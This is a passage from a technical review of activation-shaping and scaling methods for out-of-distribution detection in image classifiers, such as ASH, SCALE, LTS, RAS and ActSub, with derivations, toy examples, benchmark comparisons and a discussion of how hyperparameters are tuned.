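ASH-P improves on plain energy in all four columns, which is relevant to the later dispute about pruning. ASH-B and ASH-S improve on plain energy by much more. On the ResNet-50, most of ASH-S's advantage over ReAct comes from Textures, where FPR95 is 47.30% with ReAct and 11.93% with ASH-S. ASH-S is worse than ReAct on the two scene datasets, with 27.98% versus 24.20% on SUN and 39.78% versus 33.85% on Places365.

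The best form also varies with the network. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, ASH-S at *p* = 90 barely improved on energy (52.09% against 54.33%), while ASH-B at *p* = 65 reached 32.20%. On a DenseNet-121, ASH-B at *p* = 65 improved only slightly on energy (47.08% against 50.40%), but at *p* = 90 it reached 30.38%.

Several ablations on the ResNet-50 changed one part of ASH-S at a time:

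| Version of ASH-S, *p* = 90 | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 22.80 |
| Multiplies by *r* instead of $e^r$ | 36.72 |
| Uses one threshold for all inputs, from training data | 54.74 |
| Acts before the last ReLU of block 4 | 34.69 |
| Acts before the last ReLU of block 3 | 98.51 |

The shared threshold removes nearly all of the gain, probably because it makes *r* depend on the overall size of the activations. An input with uniformly small activations would have little above the shared threshold, so its *r* would be large even if the small activations are a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

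The scaling seems to cause the damage in block 3, where ASH-S cut ID accuracy from 76% to 5% but ASH-P left it at 75%. The factor $e^r$ is never below 2.72, so the remaining layers receive values several times larger than in training. At the penultimate layer, where only one linear step remains, ASH-S lowered ID accuracy by about one point, to 74.98%.

Djurisic and colleagues also tried replacing the activations left after pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10. At *p* = 65, this gave an FPR95 of 45.37%, well below the energy score's 58.41%. Knowing which units are most active is therefore useful even without their values. At *p* = 90, the FPR95 was 59.35%, slightly worse than energy's.

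### What SCALE changes

SCALE multiplies the whole activation vector by the factor that ASH-S applies to the survivors:

$$\tilde{h} = e^{r} h$$

The percentile *p* now determines only which activations count towards $Q_p$. Scaling all activations by the same factor does not change the predicted class, except possibly through the biases.

On the toy network, both inputs have a total activation of 4.4. With the top half of the activations counted, the ID input's two largest sum to 3.6, so *r* = 4.4/3.6 ≈ 1.22. The OOD input's two largest sum to 4.1, so *r* ≈ 1.07. SCALE multiplies the ID activations by about 3.39 and the OOD activations by about 2.92. The energy scores become about 12.23 and 11.41, so the ID input correctly scores higher.

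The ratio measures how evenly the activation is spread across units. It is close to 1 when a few units hold nearly all the activation, and it approaches its maximum, 1/(1 − *p*) with *p* as a fraction, when all units are about equally active. At the 85th percentile, that maximum is about 6.7. Doubling every activation leaves *r* unchanged, so it doesn't measure their overall size. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connect a low *r* with the pattern behind ReAct, in which an OOD input produces outsized activations in a few units.

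They also show that multiplying the logits by a large factor makes the energy score almost equal to the top logit, because the gaps between the logits grow. On a ResNet-50, the top logit made up 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images before scaling. Afterwards it made up at least 99.9% for both. Ignoring the biases, this gives a simple approximation:

$$S_{\text{SCALE}} \approx e^{r} \max_k z_k, \qquad \log S_{\text{SCALE}} \approx r + \log \max_k z_k$$

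So SCALE combines the maximum logit with a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. An input whose *r* is lower by 0.1 needs a top logit about 10.5% larger to get the same score. The approximation also helps explain why multiplying by exp(*r*) worked better than multiplying by *r*. With plain *r*, the logarithm of the score would contain log *r* instead of *r*, so a small difference in *r* around *r* = 2 would have half as much effect on it.

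On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Xu and colleagues found that SCALE did better than both the maximum logit and ASH-S. The table gives AUROC in percent on OpenOOD v1.5.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.58 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH-S | 79.63 | 96.47 |
| SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 |

SCALE and the maximum logit differ by about five points on near-OOD data and seven on far-OOD data. Given the approximation, most of this difference should come from *r*. Removing the pruning step added 1.7 points on near-OOD data and almost nothing on far-OOD data.

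SCALE also did better than ASH-S in the tests that Djurisic and colleagues had used. Its average FPR95 was 20.05% on the ImageNet ResNet-50, 12.57% on CIFAR-10 and 38.99% on CIFAR-100, each two to three points lower than that of ASH-S. ASH-S remained slightly better on Textures with ImageNet as ID data (11.93% against 12.93%), so pruning may help a little on some data.

### The argument that scaling helps and pruning hurts

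Xu and colleagues reuse ReAct's rectified Gaussian model, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for both ID and OOD activations. They assume that ID activations have a higher mean than OOD activations and the same variance, which implies

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{ID}}}{\sigma_{\text{ID}}} > \frac{\mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\sigma_{\text{OOD}}}$$

Their proposition says that, under this condition, there is a range of percentiles for which

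$$\frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}} < \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}}$$

The largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Since *r* is the inverse of this share, ID inputs have a larger *r*.

The published proof drops a term and uses a first-order approximation, but neither is necessary. Write γ = μ/σ, and let $z_p$ be the *p*-th percentile of a standard normal distribution. For a large number of units, the model gives

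$$r = \frac{\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \phi(\gamma)}{(1-p)\gamma + \phi(z_p)}$$

where *p* is a fraction, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The numerator is the average activation and the denominator is the average contribution from activations above the percentile, both divided by σ. Differentiating with respect to γ shows that *r* rises with γ exactly when

$$\frac{\phi(z_p)}{1-\Phi(z_p)} > \frac{\phi(-\gamma)}{1-\Phi(-\gamma)}$$

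The function φ/(1 − Φ) is always increasing, so this holds whenever $z_p > -\gamma$. Within the model, the proposition is therefore true whenever the percentile threshold is above zero and pruning removes some positive activation. At the 85th percentile, *r* ≈ 2.26 for γ = 0.5 and *r* ≈ 1.71 for γ = 0. A higher mean relative to the spread leaves fewer units at zero and makes the active ones more similar.

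Xu and colleagues call the left-hand side of that inequality *C*(*p*). In their tests, near-OOD AUROC rose from 79.31% at *p* = 65 to 81.36% at *p* = 85, then fell to 73.40% at *p* = 95. They connect this drop with a sharp fall in *C*(*p*) near the 95th percentile, but their formula for *C*(*p*) rises steadily with *p*, so it can't explain the drop. Their other suggestion, that *r* becomes unreliable at high percentiles because $Q_p$ depends on very few units, is more convincing. At *p* = 95, only about 102 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 units count toward $Q_p$.

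Xu and colleagues use the same inequality to argue against pruning. Pruning removes a share 1 − 1/*r* of an input's activation, and this share is larger for ID inputs. They infer that pruning also lowers ID energy scores by a larger share, which brings ID and OOD scores closer together.

This last step is weak because, as with ReAct, the effect on a logit depends on the weights. In the toy network, pruning removes 0.8 of activation from the ID input and 0.3 from the OOD input, but their energy scores fall by almost the same amount, 0.10 and 0.11. The units pruned from the ID input have zero weight for its predicted class. In a real network, the weights on many of the small activations may partly cancel. Scaling avoids this problem because it multiplies every contribution to a logit by the same factor.

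To test the two operations separately, Xu and colleagues plotted AUROC against the percentile *p*. With scaling alone, AUROC rose until *p* = 85. With pruning alone, it fell as *p* increased, and ASH, which does both, lay in between. The distributions of *r* for ImageNet and iNaturalist images were also clearly separated. These results are good evidence that the scaling factor is responsible for ASH-S's performance on this network.

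It is weaker evidence that pruning itself is harmful. On the same kind of network, Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-P at *p* = 60 raised average AUROC from 86.17% to 89.04%, using partly different OOD sets. Both findings could hold if light pruning helps and heavier pruning gradually undoes the gain. The abstract of the SCALE paper calls pruning "detrimental" without qualification, but the evidence better fits the milder claim in the paper's list of contributions, that pruning may hurt in some scenarios.

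### Where the condition fails

As the discussion of ReAct noted, this condition fails in three of the four main OpenOOD setups, even though all four have rectified penultimate activations. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana also measured the shares directly, using

$$\Gamma(p) = \frac{Q_p^{\text{OOD}}}{Q^{\text{OOD}}} - \frac{Q_p^{\text{ID}}}{Q^{\text{ID}}}$$

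A positive Γ means that *r* is generally larger for ID inputs, as SCALE requires. In the three setups where this condition failed, Γ was negative for most percentiles. At those percentiles, pruning generally removes a larger share of activation from OOD inputs than from ID inputs, and scaling enlarges OOD activations more. They conclude that pruning separates ID from OOD inputs better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles in these setups.

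Their detection results only partly agree. The table gives average AUROC in percent, with each method at its tuned setting.

| ID data and network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 89.31 | 89.47 | 82.90 | 85.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15 | 80.52 | 80.34 | 81.52 | 81.29 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51 | 88.13 | 88.02 | 90.51 | 90.29 |
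| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 85.44 | 89.68 | 90.42 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit their conclusion well. ASH-P loses half a point relative to energy, while SCALE loses almost five. But SCALE beats ASH-P in the other three rows, although the condition holds in only one setup, so the condition isn't necessary for scaling to help. One possible reason is that the tuned percentile falls in the narrower range where Γ is positive. Another is that SCALE can improve detection if *r* is larger for the ID input in pairs with similar top logits, even when the average *r* over all images is larger for OOD inputs.

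The measurements refute the assumption that trained networks generally have a higher μ/σ on ID data, and therefore the general claim that scaling helps and pruning hurts. They don't refute the proposition, which applies only when its condition holds, or SCALE's ResNet-50 results. In Guglielmo and Masana's own test on that network, SCALE improved on energy by more than six points and did better than every form of ASH.

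ASH-P also improves slightly on energy in three of the four rows, including the ResNet-50 row. Adding pruning to scaling has a small effect. ASH-S is ahead of SCALE by 0.2 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but behind it by 0.7 on ImageNet and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Pruning therefore seems to matter much less than the scaling factor.

The poor CIFAR-10 result is probably due more to the network than to the dataset. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that SCALE cut average FPR95 from 26.55% to 12.57%. It also improved AUROC on SVHN, Textures and Places365, which were also used as OOD sets in the ResNet-18 test.

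### Clipping and scaling look for different patterns

ReAct relies on OOD inputs producing outsized values in individual units, while SCALE relies on them having a smaller share of their activation below the percentile. An input can have one property without the other. Halving the toy OOD input's activations lowers its largest value to 1.9, below the limit of 2, so ReAct no longer changes it, but its *r* stays at 1.07. An OOD input with activations (2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3) exceeds the limit in every unit, and ReAct lowers its energy score from about 6.0 to 5.1. But because its activations are nearly equal, its *r* is 1.92, and SCALE multiplies them by 6.8, twice the factor for the ID input.

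ReAct and SCALE also use different statistical models. Under ReAct's model, both clipping and scaling should help, because μ/σ is lower for OOD data. SCALE assumes equal variances and a higher mean for ID data. Under that assumption, scaling should still help, but clipping should hurt, because more ID activations would exceed a shared limit and clipping would remove more from them.

To see which pattern real networks follow, Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size and averaged them at each rank. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, OOD images had higher values than ID images at the top ranks and lower values at the bottom, which suits both ReAct and SCALE. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, OOD images had weaker top activations and stronger small ones, so neither method's assumption holds. There, ReAct lowers AUROC by 0.7 points and SCALE lowers it by 4.8, probably because clipping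 leaves most activations unchanged while SCALE's exponential factor changes every logit.

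## Fitting the scaling to each input or to a reference profile

SCALE computes a separate factor for each image, but it uses the same percentile and exponential for all images. ReAct applies one limit to every unit. As the previous section showed, such fixed rules suit some networks much better than others. Later methods replace them with rules that depend on the individual image, the ID data or the classifier's weights.

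### Scaling the logits: LTS

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose LTS, which multiplies the logits instead of the activations. They wanted a method that needs no training data, leaves the activations alone and also works on transformers. With *r* = *Q*/*Q*<sub>p</sub> as in SCALE, the score is

$$S_{\text{LTS}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r^2 z_k}$$

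By default, *Q*<sub>p</sub> sums the largest 5% of the activations. If a network has negative activations, LTS sets them to zero when computing *r*, but computes the logits from the original activations.

Moving the factor to the logits changes little by itself. The final layer is linear, so apart from the biases, multiplying every activation by a number multiplies every logit by the same number. What really separates LTS from SCALE is $r^2$ in place of $e^r$. If the top logit dominates the energy score, then

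$$\log S_{\text{LTS}} \approx 2\log r + \log \max_k z_k$$

The exponent of the scaling factor is *r* in SCALE and 2 log *r* in LTS. The two methods are equally sensitive to a small change in *r* at *r* = 2, with LTS more sensitive below that value and SCALE above it. On the toy network, with the top half of the activations counted, LTS multiplies the ID logits by 1.49 and the OOD logits by 1.15. The energy scores become 5.49 for ID and 4.53 for OOD, so the ID score is correctly higher.

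On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, LTS reached an average FPR95 of 19.92%, against 20.05% for SCALE. The reported gain was larger on a MobileNet-v2, from 38.04% to 32.65%. Clipping seems to add little once the score includes *r*. When Djurisic and colleagues combined LTS with ReAct, computing *r* before clipping, the average FPR95 was 19.74% on the ResNet-50, barely better than LTS alone, and 33.57% on the MobileNet-v2, slightly worse.

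### A percentile for each image: AdaSCALE

*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) keeps the formula for the scaling factor but varies the percentile from image to image. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in the denominator of *r* and so gives a larger factor. AdaSCALE therefore tries to assign high percentiles to images that look ID and low ones to images that look OOD. To tell them apart, it perturbs the image, as ODIN and PRO do, but measures the change in the activations rather than in the score.

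1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the pixel values, and select the 5% of values with the smallest slopes.
2. Move each selected value by ε in the direction of its slope, and run the altered image through the network to get new activations $h^{\varepsilon}$.
3. Add up the changes in the units that were most active originally (the top 1%, or about 20 units on a ResNet-50):

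$$D = \sum_{i \in \text{top } 1\%} |h_i^{\varepsilon} - h_i|$$

4. Compute $U = \lambda D + C$, where *C* is the sum of the positive new activations over the 5% of units that were most active originally, and λ = 10.
5. Find *F*, the share of held-out ID images whose *U* is no higher than this image's, and set

$$p = p_{\min} + (1 - F)(p_{\max} - p_{\min})$$

6. Apply SCALE's factor at this percentile (AdaSCALE-A) or LTS's factor (AdaSCALE-L).

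Suppose the percentile *p* can range from 60 to 85. An image with *F* = 0.2, whose *U* is smaller than that of most ID images, gets *p* = 80. An image with *F* = 0.9, whose *U* is unusually large, gets *p* = 62.5. If all activations were equal, *r* would be 5 for the first image and about 2.7 for the second.

The method relies on Regmi's observation that the strongest activations of a ResNet-50 shift more for OOD images than for ID images. This resembles PRO's premise that OOD inputs are less stable. Stoica and colleagues found the opposite for scores, with noise making ImageNet scores vary more for ID images. Both findings can be true, because a score can be unstable while the strongest activations are steady. Changing random pixels worked about as well as changing the ones the method selects, but changing the most influential pixels made detection worse.

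The term *C* counteracts *D* because it tends to be larger for ID images. Regmi added it because the shift alone varies a lot and could produce scaling factors that dominate the logits. Adding *C* cut far-OOD FPR95, averaged over eight ImageNet networks, from 42.63% to 30.11%.

With a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE-A lowered near-OOD FPR95 from SCALE's 67.76% to 58.98%, and far-OOD FPR95 from 21.44% to 17.84%. The near-OOD average includes ImageNet-O, which OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out, so these figures are not comparable with the OpenOOD results in earlier sections.

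### Statistics from before the pooling step: Catalyst

When a convolutional network averages each channel down to one penultimate activation, a channel with responses (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (0, 0, 0, 4) both end up as 1, although their maxima are 1 and 4. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, argue that this averaging discards useful information. Their method takes a statistic $f_i$ of each channel before the averaging (its mean, standard deviation or maximum), clips it at a limit *c*, and multiplies an existing score by the sum:

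$$S_{\text{Catalyst}} = S \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min(f_i, c)$$

They usually apply it to the energy score or to ReAct. In the toy network, with the mean as the statistic and *c* = 2, the clipped activations sum to 4.4 for the ID input and 2.6 for the OOD input. Multiplying the ReAct scores of 3.85 and 2.41 by these sums gives 16.9 and 6.3. Unlike SCALE's *r*, this factor depends on the overall size of the activations, so it helps only if ID inputs tend to have a larger clipped total.

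The table gives average FPR95 in percent. Hassan and colleagues re-ran the older methods themselves.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.50 | 70.21 | 57.48 |
| ReAct | 29.76 | 57.76 | 30.77 |
| SCALE | 21.05 | 48.10 | 21.89 |
| Catalyst (mean) on ReAct | 19.88 | 41.93 | 17.02 |
| Catalyst (maximum) on ReAct | 13.19 | 34.66 | 17.64 |

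The CIFAR results support the argument about lost information, since the maximum does much better than the mean. The ImageNet result does not support it, because the channel means work slightly better than the maxima there, and those means are the penultimate activations that every other method already has. The gain on that network must come from the total size of the clipped activations. Hassan and colleagues also report that Catalyst improved only marginally on SCALE with CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set for CIFAR-10.

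### Deriving the best shape: VRA and OptFS

ReAct's flat limit and ASH's pruning threshold were both guesses about how to reshape activations. VRA, introduced earlier, instead starts from an objective. Xu and colleagues look for the function *g* of an activation *z* that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[(g(z)-z)^2\big] - 2\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[g(z)]\big)$$

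The first term penalises changes to ID activations, and the second rewards a wide gap between the ID and OOD averages. Because *g* can take any value at each *z*, one can minimise the expression separately at every *z*. Writing $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}$ for the two densities and setting the derivative with respect to *g* to zero gives

$$(g(z)-z)\,p_{\text{ID}}(z) = \lambda\big(p_{\text{ID}}(z) - p_{\text{OOD}}(z)\big)$$

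Dividing by $p_{\text{ID}}(z)$ gives the solution quoted in the section on ReAct. That solution depends on the OOD density, which a real detector does not have, so VRA only approximates its shape. VRA zeroes activations below α and clips those above β, where both thresholds are percentiles of the ID activations. With α = 0.4 and β = 2, the toy OOD input becomes (0, 0, 0, 2.0) and its energy score drops to 2.24, a little below ReAct's 2.41, while the ID score stays at about 3.84.

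The exact solution also raises moderate activations. A variant, VRA+, does this by adding a constant to every value between α and β. It still sets larger values to β, so activations that started just below β end up higher than those that started above it. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, VRA+ had an average FPR95 of 23.31%, about two points lower than VRA's.

VRA does better than clipping or pruning alone on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 is 17.74%, several points below ReAct and ASH-P. ASH-S beats even VRA+ on both datasets, but by less than a point. VRA's derivation considers only functions of a single activation, so it doesn't cover ASH-S, whose scaling factor depends on the whole activation vector.

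In the feature-shaping paper discussed earlier, Zhao and colleagues also derived a version, usually called OptFS, that needs no OOD data. Kim and colleagues give the algorithm as follows.

1. Divide the range of ID activations into *K* equal intervals, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. For each interval *k*, average the products $w_{\hat{y},i}h_i$ of the ID activations that fall in it, where ŷ is the predicted class. Call this average contribution $I_k$.
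3. Turn the contributions into multipliers: $\theta = \sqrt{K}\, I / \lVert I \rVert_2$.
4. For a new input, multiply each activation by the θ of its interval, set activations outside the range to zero, and use the resulting logit of the originally predicted class as the score, without its bias.

An interval gets a large multiplier if its activations usually support the predicted class, and one near zero if their contributions mostly cancel. The calculation therefore uses the weights directly, whereas VRA's objective does not include them.

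OptFS was meant to work across architectures. On a ResNet-50, Djurisic and colleagues list an FPR95 of 28.78% for its better version, which places it between ReAct and VRA. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, they list an AUROC of about 86%, compared with 82% for ReAct and 35% for VRA. VRA's lower threshold also sets negative activations to zero, which probably removes much of the information that a transformer's final layer uses.

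### Replacing the sizes with a reference profile: RAS

Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), goes further than reshaping the activations by discarding their sizes. It has no percentile to tune.

1. For each image in a set of ID images, sort the penultimate activations from largest to smallest.
2. Average the sorted lists rank by rank. The result is a reference profile $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_m$.
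3. For a new input, find which unit has the largest activation, which has the second largest, and so on. Replace the *j*-th largest activation with $\mu_j$, leaving it in its original unit.
4. Compute the logits and a base score as usual.

Suppose the reference profile for the toy network is (2.1, 1.5, 0.6, 0.2).

| Input | Original activations | After RAS | Logits A, B, C | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
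| ID | 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.1, 1.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 3.6, 0.8, 2.1 | 3.85 |
| OOD | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 3.8 | 1.5, 0.6, 0.2, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.3, 0.8 | 3.01 |

The ID input hardly changes, because its sorted activations were already close to the profile. In the OOD input, the fourth unit is still the largest and the third still the smallest, but the largest value has dropped from 3.8 to 2.1. An input of (1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.3) has the same order of units, so it would get the same score.

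After RAS, every input has the same total activation and the same spread, so SCALE's *r* would be identical for all of them. Inputs then differ only in how their units rank, and an input scores highly if a single class strongly weights its most active units.

RAS lowers some activations and raises others, whereas ReAct only lowers them. Guglielmo and Masana tested each direction alone. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, lowering the activations above the profile improved average AUROC over plain energy by 2.01 points, raising those below it improved it by 2.17, and doing both improved it by 2.86. Each direction helped on average in all four OpenOOD setups, although raising activations added almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

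The improvement came from a narrower spread of scores. On ImageNet, the standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID scores and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD scores. The gap between the average scores shrank proportionally less, from 4.85 to 4.39, so it grew by about a quarter relative to the spread. This illustrates Zhao and colleagues' point that a gap between averages means little by itself.

Discarding the sizes also makes detection worse when they are informative, as they seem to be on the ResNet-50. On that network, RAS with the energy score reached an average AUROC of 86.55%, slightly below ReAct and almost four points below SCALE. The main advantage of RAS is that it also works on networks with negative activations, where SCALE often fails.

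### Using the classifier's weights: ActSub and anti-coherence

Some changes to the activations have no effect on the logits. In the toy network, adding (1, −1, 1, −1) to the activations changes no logit, because the additions cancel in each class. The component along this direction (scaled to length 1) is 0.3 for the ID input and −1.8 for the OOD input. Much of the imbalance that did not show in the sums therefore lies in a direction that does not affect the logits. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 penultimate activations and 1,000 classes, so it has at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind.

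Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use these directions in a method called ActSub. They apply a singular value decomposition to the final layer's weights, which gives a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. The first *k* directions define the "decisive" part of an activation vector, and the rest define the "insignificant" part. They choose *k* so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images. ActSub then combines two scores:

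- It applies SCALE to the decisive part and computes the energy score. Zöngür and colleagues argue that SCALE otherwise gives different factors to vectors with the same logits, since insignificant directions can change which units are largest.
- It compares the insignificant part with those of a random 10% of the training images. The score is −log(1 − *s*), where *s* is the average cosine similarity to the closest matches.

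The final score is the product of the two, with one raised to a tuned power. The next table gives AUROC on OpenOOD with an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE on the whole vector | 81.36 | 96.53 |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.90 | 93.58 |
| Similarity of the insignificant part | 67.51 | 92.74 |
| ActSub | 84.24 | 96.96 |

The near-OOD gain of about three points comes from the decisive part. That part alone does worse on far-OOD data, especially textures, and the similarity score compensates for this. The near-OOD gain also depends on the shaping method. When Zöngür and colleagues used ReAct in place of SCALE, the gain over plain ReAct was only 0.3 points.

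Anti-coherence regularized absolute scaling, by Kim and colleagues, stays closer to SCALE and needs no training images. It first corrects the ratio *r* for networks with negative activations. For the activations (3, 2, −2, −2.5), the total is 0.5 and the top half sums to 5, so *r* is 0.1, even though the activation is spread across all four units. The method uses absolute values throughout, which gives $r_{\text{abs}}$ = 9.5/5.5 ≈ 1.73.

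They then split the predicted class's logit into the contributions that raise it, which sum to $C_p$, and those that lower it, whose sizes sum to $C_n$. The anti-coherence *A* is the share that lowers it, and a larger share shrinks the scaling factor:

$$A = \frac{C_n}{C_p + C_n}, \qquad r_{\text{anti}} = r_{\text{abs}} - \lambda A, \qquad \tilde{h} = e^{r_{\text{anti}}} h$$

A logit of 4 could be 5 − 1, which gives *A* = 0.17, or 10 − 6, which gives *A* = 0.375. With λ = 3, the setting for the ResNet-50, the penalty multiplies the activations by 0.61 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. In the paper's measurements, OOD images tended to have a larger *A* than in-distribution images on every network shown.

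On Swin-B, a transformer, SCALE's average AUROC was 63.58%. Using absolute values raised it to 77.51%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.29%. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the full method reached 91.62%, compared with 86.21% for SCALE and 89.64% for energy. That result used λ = 12 and the 50th percentile, which limits *r* to between 1 and 2. With these settings, a difference of 0.1 in *A* outweighs the full range of *r*, so the CIFAR-10 result reflects the penalty more than the scaling. On CIFAR-100, the method did slightly worse than plain energy.

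### How the gains compare, and who measured them

Researchers usually test their own methods and choose or run the baselines. Kim and colleagues provide a partial check because they re-ran LTS, AdaSCALE, VRA and OptFS alongside their own method, anti-coherence. They had a reason to want anti-coherence to win, but no obvious stake in how the other methods ranked. The table gives the difference, in points, between each method's AUROC and SCALE's on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

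| Method | Paper that proposed it | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LTS | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| AdaSCALE-A | +4.8 near-OOD, +0.8 far-OOD | −1.4 |
| AdaSCALE-L | +4.4 near-OOD, +0.7 far-OOD | −0.4 |
| Catalyst (mean) on ReAct | +0.9 | not tested |
| ActSub | +1.0 | not tested |
| Anti-coherence | +0.4 | same test |
| RAS | −3.9 | not tested |

The papers use different OOD sets, so small differences between rows mean little. Even so, most gains on this network are about a point or less. In the re-run, VRA and OptFS each beat ReAct by less than a point and scored about 2.5 points below SCALE.

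The results clearly conflict only for AdaSCALE. Kim and colleagues found little difference between AdaSCALE and SCALE on SSB-hard and NINCO, the two near-OOD sets both groups used. Much of the gain Regmi reports may therefore come from ImageNet-O, though the tuning also differed. The results also conflict on other networks. Regmi found AdaSCALE-A well ahead of OptFS on average over eight networks, while Kim and colleagues found OptFS ahead by 1.8 points on average over ten, some of which Regmi also tested.

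The large gains occur mostly where SCALE does badly, as on Swin-B. Catalyst's three-point AUROC gain over SCALE on CIFAR-100 is an exception, but no other group in this comparison tested it. The abstracts report relative reductions, which can make gains look bigger. For example, Catalyst's 32.87% reduction on CIFAR-10 is a fall in FPR95 from 19.65% to 13.19%, or 6.5 points.

A weak baseline can have the same effect. LTS's five-point advantage over SCALE on MobileNet-v2 is based on an FPR95 of 38.04% for SCALE. Hassan et al. and Zöngür et al. each ran SCALE on that network with the same four OOD datasets and got about 34.2%, which would reduce the advantage to about 1.5 points.

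## Choosing the settings and counting the costs

Most of the methods so far have at least one setting, such as ReAct's percentile or ODIN's step size, and a bad value can make detection worse than using the base score alone. Nobody has the OOD inputs a system will meet in advance, so researchers tune these settings on substitute data. The closer the substitute is to the test data, the more the published result overstates the performance a user would get.

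### What researchers tune on

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's two settings separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 held-out images from that set. A deployed detector has to use the same two settings for all OOD images.

They argue that the choice of tuning set "appears to be unimportant". With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of their seven OOD sets led to the same settings, so tuning on random noise worked exactly as well as tuning on iSUN. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, roughly doubled FPR95 on iSUN and the resized sets. With the Wide ResNet, tuning on noise instead of the matching images made results 1.5 to 3.1 points worse on four of the photographic sets and 7.9 points worse on cropped LSUN.

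This is a decent answer for CIFAR-10, but they did not repeat the test on near-OOD data, where the tuning set probably matters more. When they trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data, tuning gave *T* = 1 and ε = 0.0002. For the photographic far-OOD sets, tuning the same network gave *T* = 1,000 and an ε at least ten times as large.

Sun and colleagues tuned ReAct on noise images instead of real OOD images, drawing every pixel value from a Gaussian distribution. They tried seven percentiles and chose *p* = 90 based on FPR95. They also checked that the noise produced the same kind of unusually large activations as real OOD images. The 90th percentile was also the best of the seven on the four real OOD sets. However, that agreement comes from a single ResNet-50, and they reused the 90th percentile on their other networks.

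In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues keep the setting with the highest AUROC on held-out ID and OOD images. For the CIFAR tests, they use 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images from Tiny ImageNet. For the ImageNet tests, they use 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images from OpenImage-O. The classes of these OOD images do not appear in the test data, but the images come from the same source as one of the test sets, which still helps a little. This probably improves near-OOD results on CIFAR, since Tiny ImageNet is a near-OOD set, and far-OOD results on ImageNet, since OpenImage-O is a far-OOD set.

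### Choosing the step size from ID data alone

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, proposed a rule for ODIN's step size that needs no OOD images. They fix *T* at 1,000, perturb a set of held-out ID images with each candidate ε, and keep the value that gives those images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{held-out ID}} S(\tilde{x})$$

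The candidates are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. If the best value seems to overshoot, the suggested fix is to halve it. The rule does not use class labels.

Choosing the step size that raises ID scores most doesn't always give the widest gap between ID and OOD scores. The rule relies on ODIN's premise that the perturbation raises ID scores more than OOD scores, so that a large increase on ID images should also mean a wide gap. Suppose a step of 0.0025 raises the average ID score by 1.0 and the average OOD score by 0.4, while a step of 0.01 raises them by 2.0 and 1.9. The rule picks the larger step, although it widens the gap by only 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the smaller one.

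The next table gives FPR95 for DenseNets. Hsu and colleagues took the last column from an earlier paper that used the same architecture and tuned ODIN on each OOD set.

| ID data | OOD set | MSP | ODIN, step chosen on ID data | ODIN, tuned on each OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 52.6 | 48.1 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7 | 40.8 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 51.3 | 13.8 |
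| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.7 | 40.6 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 64.7 | 29.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the rule loses most of ODIN's advantage over MSP and lowers AUROC on five of the eight OOD sets tested. One possible reason is that the candidate steps do not include zero, and the smallest, 0.0025, is larger than any step that Liang and colleagues selected for CIFAR-10, assuming both papers scale pixel values the same way.

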